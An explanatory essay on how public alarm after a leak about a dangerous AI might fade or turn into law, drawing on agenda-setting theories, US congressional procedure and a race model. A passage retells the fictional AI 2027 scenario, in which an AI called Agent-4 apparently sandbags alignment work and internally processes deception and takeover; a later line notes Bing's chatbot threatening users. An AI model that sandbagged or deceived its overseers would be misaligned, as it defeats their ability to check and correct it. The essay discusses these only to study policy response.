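# How Long Public Alarm Lasts After a Revelation of AI Danger, and When It Becomes Law

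## The question, the leak scenario and the basic terms

Public alarm about a dangerous technology can rise within days of a vivid event, but a law can take months or years. Political scientists, who have studied this mismatch in many fields, call the sudden event a focusing event and the short period afterwards, when a proposal has an unusual chance of becoming law, a policy window. The scenario here is a leak or disclosure showing that an AI system is dangerous, after which a large part of the public wants a pause in AI development. How long that pressure would last and what would turn it into binding law are open questions, which the AI incidents of 2026 have made practical.

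### A leak in October 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed fictional account of such a case. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues describe how they thought AI development might go up to the end of the decade, much of it month by month. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

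By September 2027 OpenBrain is running Agent-4, an AI system the public has never heard of. The company uses an older system, Agent-3, to test and monitor it. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also flag a good deal of processing about deception and AI takeover. Each anomaly could be innocent, but together they worry the company's human alignment researchers enough to prompt an internal memo, and the safety team asks to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and their rival DeepCent is two months behind.

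In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The story also cites test results on bioweapons, persuasion and the automation of office work. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash that follows. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

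An Oversight Committee, rather than any of these people, makes the decision. The White House creates it by expanding its existing contract with OpenBrain, and its members are company leaders and several government employees. The concerned researchers present their case, less concerned colleagues argue the other side, and the committee votes, apparently before the end of October. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure and the members' own fears.

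So the pressure does have an effect in the second ending, but only by influencing ten people in a room. Neither ending includes a statute that pauses AI. After the vote to slow down, Congress approves some payments to workers who have lost their jobs. The president later uses the Defense Production Act, an old law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that this works because the companies' leaders cooperate and do not sue. In another footnote, they say they gave Congress and the courts minor roles because these institutions are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

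The two endings also differ in how long the alarm lasts. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain announces extra safeguards, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the holiday season, about two months after the leak, is a time of great optimism. After the vote to slow down, the president and the chief executive promise to take safety seriously, but the public does not believe them and still mostly favours stopping AI at the primaries of March 2028, five months after the leak.

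*AI 2027* is a scenario that provides a dated sequence of events to compare with the record of real alarms. It is not evidence of how people behave, because the public in it reacts as five writers thought it would. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. They aimed to predict rather than advise, but they describe the result as one of many possible futures and say that their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026.

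### Leak, disclosure, pause, salience

A leak is the release of inside information without the organisation's consent. OpenBrain's whistleblower leaks the memo; if OpenBrain had published the findings itself, that would have been a company disclosure. The difference probably affects what follows, because a company that discloses can choose the day and announce a remedy in the same statement. A leak removes both advantages and raises the suspicion that more remains hidden.

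A pause is a halt, for a fixed or indefinite period, to training or deploying some class of AI systems. Pauses vary widely in scope, from switching off Agent-4 while older models keep running to the general halt that foreign governments demand at their summits. Binding law means rules that a state can enforce with penalties. A company's promise is a voluntary commitment, even if the company signs it at the White House.

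Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. In the scenario, 60% of Americans already disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve in July 2027, three months before the leak, and the company carries on regardless. After the leak, 20% name AI as the most important problem facing the country. In the slowdown ending, that puts AI at the top of the polling firm Gallup's list for the first time. Opinion was already hostile, and the leak raised the salience of AI. A survey in which a large majority favours a pause measures opinion, and it may not show whether anyone would vote, protest or phone a senator over it.

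### Company pause, executive order, statute

"Restraint" after a leak can mean a company's own pause, an executive order or a statute. These differ in speed, and even more in how easy they are to reverse.

A few managers at a company can stop a training run or withdraw a model in a day. They can start again just as quickly, usually without having to explain why to anyone outside the company. A pause by one company also doesn't stop its competitors. OpenBrain's leaders resist their own safety team with this in mind, because stopping alone could give China the lead.

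An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it has to rest on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president, and a successor can revoke it. The dispute over state AI laws shows how quickly a president can issue an order and how limited its effect can be. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Five months later President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursues a similar aim without Congress. The order could not cancel the state laws itself, so it set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler,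 head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued throughout that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. A year on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override those laws were still an order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute.

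A statute takes longest because both chambers of Congress have to agree on one text and the president has to sign it or lose an override vote. It is also hard to undo, since a repeal must go through the same steps. This matters when alarm is brief. Once the public has moved on, a company can quietly resume what it had paused and a new president can revoke an order, but a statute stays in force until a new majority repeals it, unless legislators gave it an expiry date. Legislators can also underfund the enforcing agency, or back down before the law has had much effect. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and from Elon Musk's company xAI, and in May 2026 replaced the act with a milder law before any court had ruled.

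### How a bill becomes federal law

A federal bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Several committees can claim a subject as broad as AI, and they guard their claims. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dispute after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. After Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, declined to rule out a special panel on AI, some of the party's incoming committee leaders lobbied against it, reportedly to protect their jurisdictions.

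After committee, a bill goes to the floor, meaning the full chamber. The House can pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. That leaves them four votes short even if they all agree.

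Budget measures can avoid the threshold through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority once both chambers have adopted a budget plan. The Rio Times' *What the Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026) gives the 2025 tax law as an example. Senate rules largely confine reconciliation to taxing and spending, so a ban on training some class of AI systems would be hard to pass this way. Democrats could also change the filibuster itself, but they are divided on this, and Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that the president's veto could make even a sweeping change useless until 2029.

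Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of both chambers vote for the bill again, a rule that The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) cites as a limit on the new majority's plans. Lau and colleagues' figures give Democrats at least 259 seats in the House. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to break with their president. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in 2025, when one party held the White House and both chambers. If a leak like the one in their scenario came in October 2027, the opposition would already run the committees and issue the subpoenas, so hearings would be easy to arrange. A pause statute would still need Republican votes in the Senate and, short of an override, the president's consent.

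The congressional calendar also limits the time for passing a law, because any bill not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapses. The Indian Express' *US Congress lame-duck session explained* (2026) describes the "lame-duck" weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Members who have lost their seats keep their full powers in those weeks and no longer have to think about re-election. A bill responding to an October 2027 leak would have between fourteen and fifteen months before it lapsed. A bill responding to a leak in the autumn of an election year would have a few weeks, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with new members.

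Sponsors who are short of time try to attach their measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly let fail. Two were pending at the start of December 2026. One was needed to extend federal funding beyond 11 December, and the other was the annual defence policy bill, which had passed the House but not the Senate. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials regarded a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive as a Chinese intelligence asset, and within weeks members of both parties were pushing to add stricter export controls on AI chips to the defence bill. Must-pass bills can also carry measures that limit AI regulation. The 2025 budget bill included the moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it.

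That moratorium was an attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal law that sets a ceiling overrides stricter state rules, so a modest one may leave developers freer than before, while a law that sets a floor lets stricter state rules stand. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill on developers of very large models, would have barred states from placing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed turning that clause into a floor.

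In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules weigh most on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because three years is a very long time in AI. Both sides have reasons to hold out, so a safety bill with wide support can still stall over a clause preempting state rules.

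### Two questions for the evidence

The first question is how many weeks or months AI stays salient enough after a leak for officials to see a downside to doing nothing. News coverage, internet searches and answers to the most-important-problem question can help measure this, though they may fall at different rates.

The second question, about conversion, is which conditions decide whether strong pressure leads to binding law, an executive order, a company's promise or nothing. The answer to the first question does not settle this one. Attention that halves within a few weeks may still be enough to produce a law if a bill is already drafted and a funding deadline is near. Years of public hostility to AI companies may produce no statute if 41 senators keep blocking the bill or the president is ready to veto it.

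## Theories of how a sudden event leads to a law

Scholars have several theories of how a sudden event can lead to a law. They agree that attention alone is not enough but differ over what else is needed. Some political scientists stress a proposal drafted in advance, others stress the groups that take up the event, and others stress a change in who gets to decide. An economist and a legal scholar focus on the alarm itself and how it can grow out of proportion to the danger.

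### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He built on an older "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* for the Brookings Institution. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately, and some solutions are "looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon saw government working in much the same way, with three largely independent streams running side by side.

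The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as theirs to fix. Many bad conditions are never seen this way. Statistics can draw attention to a condition, as can complaints about an existing programme. But *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon thought problems often needed a push as well, which a crisis or disaster can provide.

In the stream of proposals, civil servants, academics, lobbyists and congressional staff draft and revise solutions, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The proposals that do best are technically workable, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream covers elections, party strength, interest groups and the "national mood". Kingdon used "national mood" to mean elected officials' perception of the public's preferences, so a week of angry phone calls can change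 it even if poll results stay the same.

A law becomes likely when the three streams meet, which seldom happens without help. Someone has to present the event as an example of the problem their proposal solves, and find politicians with a reason to back it before the window closes. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or private citizens. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) lists what they need to succeed: a persuasive story, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that exists before they start drawing attention to the problem.

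Having a bill drafted beforehand matters a good deal for a pause. After a leak like the one in *AI 2027*, a legislator who wanted to act within weeks would probably use an existing bill such as the FRONTIER Act. A public that demanded a halt to training could end up with an audit law because somebody had already drafted one. Companies can also be policy entrepreneurs. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé reviews, call the big technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

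Kingdon wrote mainly about how issues reach the agenda. Herweg and colleagues, also cited in Signé's review, extended his account to what happens next by splitting his policy window in two. During an agenda window, an entrepreneur joins a problem to a proposal and gets it under discussion. During a decision window, the sponsors have to gather votes and get past anyone with a veto. A leak could open the agenda window overnight, but it would do much less to get a bill past the Senate's 60-vote threshold or the president's veto in the decision window. Øvald adds that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to act, which politicians then bargain over.

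Critics of the framework complain that it is too flexible to test. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment. Cairney and Zahariadis have tried to fix this by giving each stream measurable indicators, such as a proposal's budgetary cost or the amount of organised opposition. Researchers could at least use these to score a bill to pause AI development before the vote.

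### Birkland's focusing event

Kingdon applied the term "focusing event" to disasters and crises, but also to powerful symbols and to a policymaker's own experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, had offered a narrower definition in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. It has four parts:

- The event is sudden and relatively rare.
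- It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future.
- The actual or potential harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or "community of interest".
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

Birkland calls an event that meets all four conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will have much effect on the agenda.

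The effect of a sudden event depends heavily on what organised groups do with it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes how groups try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Typically, a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs the policy, and the groups that want to change it have been losing. The event brings those groups news coverage and evidence of failure. They can argue, as Petridou and colleagues put it, that the harm would have been smaller or absent "if only" the government had acted. Reporters, voters and legislators who had taken no side then join the conflict. The people who benefit from existing policy want to keep the conflict small, so they may call the event a freak accident or announce that they have already fixed the fault.

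The same kind of event can matter a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. According to Signé, Birkland found that the effect varied with how interested the public already was, how clear the causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to mobilise. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle ends with the public losing interest. Birkland is more hopeful, because he thinks an event can lead to a lasting law before that happens.

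Drawing on later research, DeLeo and colleagues caution that a single event tends not to open a policy window. Windows more often open after several events have built up experience of the same problem. They add that on bitterly contested subjects, such as guns after a school shooting, rival camps fill the debate with their own versions of the problem, and often no law follows. When a law does pass, it may only give existing programmes more money.

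### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993 to explain why policies often stay much the same for years and then change sharply. The theory starts with what they call a policy monopoly, in which a few institutions control who takes part in decisions and how everyone else understands the issue. While the issue looks technical, outsiders leave it to the specialists and complaints have little effect. Change comes when someone redefines the issue so that other institutions have a reason to claim authority over it. Each new participant attracts more attention, which brings in further participants, and policy can then change a great deal in a short time.

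Campaigners who are losing in one institution can also look for a better hearing in another, a tactic that Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. This helps explain the ending of *AI 2027* in which the pressure works. The leak changes how people see Agent-4's odd behaviour, from an engineering matter for one company to a national danger, and Congress and foreign governments want a say. But the Oversight Committee makes the decision. Because the decision stays largely with insiders, the lack of a statute is roughly what the theory would predict. Preemption matters for a similar reason, since a federal ceiling on state AI laws would close fifty legislatures to campaigners who had lost in Congress.

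The theory also gives reason not to read too much into a run of failures, since a monopoly that has survived nine alarms may break at the tenth. This makes the theory hard to refute and not much use for predicting dates.

### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains how public alarm grows. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. A vivid news story therefore makes a danger seem more likely. People talk about it and reporters write more stories, which makes examples even easier to recall. This loop, called an availability cascade, keeps raising the perceived risk even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

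Kuran and Sunstein identify two social processes that drive a cascade of public alarm. Most people know little about toxic chemicals or nuclear reactors, so they treat other people's alarm as information. Some have doubts but keep quiet because they expect disapproval. Politicians respond to the alarm and can pass a law before anyone has measured the risk properly. Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about laws aimed at small or imaginary risks and wanted institutions that would slow the process down, but a cascade can just as well spread a correct warning.

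One reason a leak about AI could set off a cascade is that hardly any newspaper readers can check a claim about deception inside a neural network, so most will go by how others react. But a memo about test scores that improve when researchers add noise is not vivid, so the bioweapons results in the same fictional New York Times story would probably spread further.

The theory also implies that people appear more alarmed at the peak of a cascade than they privately are, since some are only going along with others. Pressure from those people could disappear quickly once doubt becomes respectable. Reassurance can also spread through a cascade, as it seems to in the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee decides to continue AI development.

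### Does a leak about a dangerous AI meet Birkland's definition?

DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against each part of Birkland's definition. The table lists their verdicts alongside the same test for two AI cases. The first is the leaked memo on Agent-4, and the second is an imagined case from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), in which an AI system cuts power to hospitals to balance the load on a grid.

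| Birkland's condition | COVID-19 (DeLeo and colleagues) | Leaked memo on Agent-4 | AI cuts power to hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and rare | Rare, but not sudden | Sudden, less rare after earlier AI incidents | Yes |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Yes | Reveals possible harm only | Does harm |
| Definable area or community | No, global | No | Yes |
| Known to policymakers and public at once | No, officials knew first | Company knew first, Congress learns with the public | Yes for the harm, perhaps not for the cause |

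The memo's publication is sudden enough, but DeLeo and colleagues say that suddenness matters partly because officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen the event, which shifts blame from people to chance. A leaked memo rules out that defence, since it shows that someone saw the danger and told their superiors. Campaigners then have someone to blame, and the executives and officials named in the story have a strong reason to fight.

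Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so the memo meets this part of it too. But the memo's evidence is circumstantial, which makes it much easier to dispute than a power outage at several hospitals.

The lack of damage from a leak also limits the kind of law Congress could easily pass. Between March and August 2020, Congress enacted eleven laws in response to COVID-19. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but did not try to prevent another pandemic. Relief is comparatively easy to vote for, but after a leak there would be nobody to compensate, so legislators would have to go straight to restricting an industry.

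The memo falls furthest short on the requirement that an event affect a definable community. If Agent-4 threatens anyone, it threatens everyone, and the public as a whole has no association, lawyer or particular member of Congress to represent it. This is a serious gap because Birkland's mechanism relies on groups. Office workers come closest to being such a community, since the same news story reports that AI can automate their work and some of them have unions or professional bodies. By contrast, the patients in the blacked-out hospitals are a definable community, with families, doctors, a local newspaper and two senators.

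Whether the leak meets the condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event simultaneously depends on who counts as a policymaker. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet it because health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public. Staff at OpenBrain know about the anomalies well before the leak, but Congress reads about them in the newspaper like everyone else. Advance knowledge presumably matters because it gives those in charge time to prepare their case. Before a leak, the company knows about the problem but not when it will have to answer for it. The delay also creates a second grievance, concealment, which Birkland's definition does not cover.

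COVID-19 did not fit much of the definition of a focusing event but still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, so a leak about AI danger could do the same. However, COVID-19 kept killing people for months. DeLeo and colleagues classify events by how fast evidence of a problem builds up and how long its effects last. They expect events that build fast and end soon to drop off the agenda before policymakers learn much from them. A single leak with no further revelations would fall into this category. More documents or a real accident could prolong the event and create more than one opportunity to pass a law.

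The hospital accident looks like a much better focusing event than the leaked memo, provided people can tell that an AI caused it. In the first days, one hospital might report an ordinary power cut and another a faulty software update, and lawyers for each company involved would favour explanations that protected their client. Some of the public would have lost interest by the time investigators traced the cause. With the memo, people know from the start that an AI is involved, but there is no damage to see. In Birkland's terms, an event probably needs both clear harm and a clear cause to have its full effect.

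### The dispute over "warning shots"

Writers on AI safety call such an event a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster or near-disaster that comes before a much larger one and persuades people to prevent it. Many of these writers have hoped that a warning shot would bring regulation. Tan cites a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the view that a warning shot would lead to global cooperation.

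This hope has some merit. A disaster could make AI a more prominent concern for people who already distrust the companies. It could also show worried people how many others are worried, so nobody has to be the first to raise the subject.

Critics, some of whom campaign for a pause themselves, reply that people will disagree about whether an event is a "warning shot". Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, one engineer can see it as proof of danger and another as a bug that the company has since patched. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny because it plainly could not carry out the threats. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that a long series of near misses came first, and that staff concluded from each one that the risk was tolerable.

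The critics conclude that an event will alarm people only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. They want campaigners first to do the slow work of explaining the danger, recruiting volunteers and building relations with institutions. Those who still put their hopes in sudden events can accept most of this and describe the work as preparation for a window of opportunity. The two sides still disagree about whether politics moves in jumps or by gradual persuasion, and therefore about whether campaigners should hold draft bills and money in reserve for an event or spend now.

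Another view, closer to engineering, is that accidents are useful mainly because people can study what failed, as in aviation, and that their effect on political will is secondary. Studying accidents works best where investigators have access to the evidence and the industry already wants to prevent a repeat.

Kingdon's and Birkland's theories support the critics' view that preparation is necessary, but give less support to the idea that the public must first understand AI risk. In both theories, a drafted bill, organised groups and a favourable majority can produce a law even if most voters have only a vague sense that something went wrong.

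### A race that fear does not slow

Tan, a finance scholar, raises a different objection in a December 2025 paper, revised in May 2026. He argues that competitors racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks) would not slow down, and might speed up, even if everyone read the warning correctly and concluded that a catastrophe would be far worse than they had thought.

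His model has two players. The leader deploys AGI first, at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the rival, or follower, receives a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is the larger. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels. For any S below one half, this leaves the condition for deploying:

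V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player deploys once the prize, weighted by the chance of success and by the leader's advantage in the split, exceeds the cost of entry. This threshold does not depend on D, so a warning shot that doubles everyone's estimate of D does not change it.

A player without a rival would wait until it expected to gain from deploying, which means V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a racing player in that gap deploys while expecting a loss. With invented values of 10 for I, 0.8 for π, 100 for D and zero for S, the racing player deploys once V passes 12.5, while a lone player waits until it passes 37.5. If D rises to 200, the lone player's threshold rises to 62.5 and the racing player's stays at 12.5.

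The paper has two algebra slips. Tan's thresholds imply that the gap exists when D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), but his printed condition also includes V. He also reverses a sign when he defines the gap's width. Neither slip affects the cancellation of D.

The race speeds up if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. With S at zero, the threshold becomes (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self, so a larger D lowers it. If the player puts its own chance of success (π_self) at 0.8 and its rival's (π_rival) at 0.7, raising D from 0 to 50 lowers the threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. At a D of 100 the threshold is zero, so the player would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

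These results depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that if one player holds back, the other deploys, so the model has no outcome in which both wait. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose between restraint and racing before the race begins. In that study, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, so a frightening event could matter a great deal. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far from ready, the leader could return to the lone player's higher threshold.

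Waiting has no value in the lead-or-follow comparison either. Tan assumes that time spent on safety research raises π, but he compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the question of when best to deploy for later work.

The model also treats a warning shot as changing only beliefs about D. A leak like the Agent-4 memo mainly changes beliefs about π, the chance that the system is safe, and the threshold still depends on π. In the example with S at zero and equally safe players, a fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25. The effect could be larger if the leak concerned the player's own system. With its own chance at 0.6, the rival's at 0.7 and D at 100, the threshold rises to about 33. This would slow the race only if the prize were still worth less than the new threshold and the company's leaders believed the memo. OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to believe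 it.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it changed the payoffs, and he proposes two ways to change them. Governments could require the leader to post capital, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. If S is zero, the forfeit would have to reach 2D to delay deployment until the two players together expected to gain. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller sums would still raise the threshold for deployment. Or a treaty could give the follower a share of the prize. In the example where D is 100, a 40% share would have the same effect as the full forfeit, and with an equal split neither player would gain by going first.

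Governments would have to impose either remedy, and Tan's model doesn't include a legislature. The argument therefore bears on whether fear alone will restrain the racers, but doesn't settle whether a warning shot would lead to a law that restrains them. It does suggest a problem with a purely national law. If Congress required only American companies to post capital, their threshold would rise while a Chinese rival's stayed the same, so the rival could deploy first.

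## How fast public attention fades, in theory and in measurements

A policy window is useful only if it stays open long enough to pass a law. The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known explanation of why public interest in a problem tends to fall before anyone has solved it. Later researchers timed the fall using news archives, hashtags and visits to Wikipedia. Their answers range from hours to decades, partly because they measured very different things. None of them tracked alarm about AI, so we can apply their results to a leak like the one in *AI 2027* only by analogy.

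### Downs's five stages

Downs (1972) wrote about pollution, which had recently become a major public concern in the United States. He thought public alarm about most domestic "crises" had less to do with changes in the problem than with a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the core of his article, which divides the cycle into five stages that vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

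1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and may already alarm some experts or interest groups, but most people pay little attention to it.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events make the public aware of the problem. People are frightened but also confident that the country can fix it fairly soon without changing much else.
3. **Realising the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions of people, as when cars cause smog.
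4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

A demand to pause AI development would fit the second stage, because a halt sounds simple and requires little of most voters. The third stage would begin when people considered what they might lose. Some use AI at work, some have retirement savings in AI companies, and many would worry about China catching up.

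The fifth stage differs from the first because the agencies, programmes and policies created at the peak of alarm almost always outlast it and often have some effect. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up during the 1960s "War on Poverty". It was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central public issue, though with far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. He also thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always received more attention on average than problems the public had yet to discover. A failed campaign for a pause could therefore still leave behind an office that tests AI models, with staff and a budget in place when the next incident came.

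Downs was vague about when the government acts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that people often see the cost of a solution only after a law has passed and officials have tried to carry it out. In that case, an agency already exists when interest drops. The order would probably be less favourable for an AI pause, because companies could publish estimates of its cost within days of a leak, long before either chamber of Congress voted.

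### Does AI danger meet Downs's conditions?

Downs did not expect every problem to go through the cycle. According to the extract in *Issue-attention cycle*, those that do generally have three characteristics to some degree.

The first condition is that most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does. The minority may number in the millions, but Downs said it is usually less than 15% of the population, which is too few to keep everyone else thinking about the problem. An AI system that might one day escape human control easily meets this condition, because nobody is suffering from it yet. Although it threatens everyone, most people's daily lives would be the same a month after the leak as before it.

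Worries about jobs and data centres could mean this condition no longer holds. If AI replaced a large share of office workers, or if the power demand of data centres raised electricity bills across whole regions, many people would have a regular reminder of the problem. But the harm would have to be widespread. Downs counted unemployment among his minority problems, and people who live next to a data centre are also a minority. Many more people can fear losing a job than are unemployed, but Downs wrote about suffering and did not discuss whether worry would have the same effect.

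Downs's second condition is that the arrangements causing the problem bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. His example was a ban on using fuel taxes to pay for public transport, which suited car owners and the highway lobby. AI seems to meet this condition in both ways, because many people find chatbots useful, and a small group of companies and investors has a great deal of money at stake and can afford lobbyists.

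The third condition is that the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. Television showed city riots every night in the 1960s, and people paid attention to their causes. Interest fell sharply when the riots ended, or at least when the coverage became less intense. AI is harder to classify. A machine that deceives its makers makes a good story, but a memo about test results is much less exciting, and interest in it would probably fade within a few weeks.

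If Downs is right, alarm about a possible AI catastrophe should fade, while concern about jobs might last longer. Downs also noticed that parts of a faded problem can become attached to another problem that later dominates public attention. A pause could return to the agenda this way, as a measure to protect workers. But a law to protect office jobs might restrict how employers use AI without restricting the training of more dangerous systems.

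### Tests of the cycle

Downs based his cycle on observation and did not test it with data. Peters and Hogwood looked for it in the organisation of the American federal government. They reasoned that politicians who take up a problem often create an organisation to deal with it, which leaves a dated record. They used the *United States Government Manual* to code 2,071 organisational changes between March 1933 and July 1982. They separated new organisations from "successions", in which one organisation replaced another with similar tasks or clients, and from closures without a replacement. They counted the changes by decade in fifteen policy areas, plus a category for everything else.

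Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Activity was most concentrated in the environment, with 67% of changes in the 1970s, while natural resources had only 29% in its busiest decade. Activity usually fell after the peak but stayed above its old level. In five areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. Much of the later activity was rebuilding. In commerce, for example, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

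This supports Downs's claim that attention has lasting effects, but the 66% figure deserves some caution. Education, one of the five areas, had no period after the peak because its total activity was still rising in the last decade of the data. Housing peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five. It had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about 16 per decade after its peak, so it showed no increase.

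Peters and Hogwood also compared the changes with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The polls covered twelve of the policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, in the following decade in four, and before public concern only in welfare. The government does seem to respond to public concern, but data grouped by decade can't be used to tell whether a response took three weeks or nine years. This limitation is serious when considering a pause, because an agency created in the following decade could arrive long after the system that caused the alarm.

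They did not expect an issue caused by a war or an energy crisis to go through the cycle in the usual way, since people could hardly lose interest in the Second World War while it was going on. A series of damaging AI accidents might hold public attention in the same way.

Polls on pollution, Downs's own example, show that concern and support can last after public attention peaks. *Environment an enduring concern*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of surveys. It found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. *Public opinion on the environment*, from the same institute, reports that much later, in January 1996, 12% of Americans chose air and water pollution as one of the problems that concerned them most, about the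 same as in other surveys of the 1990s.

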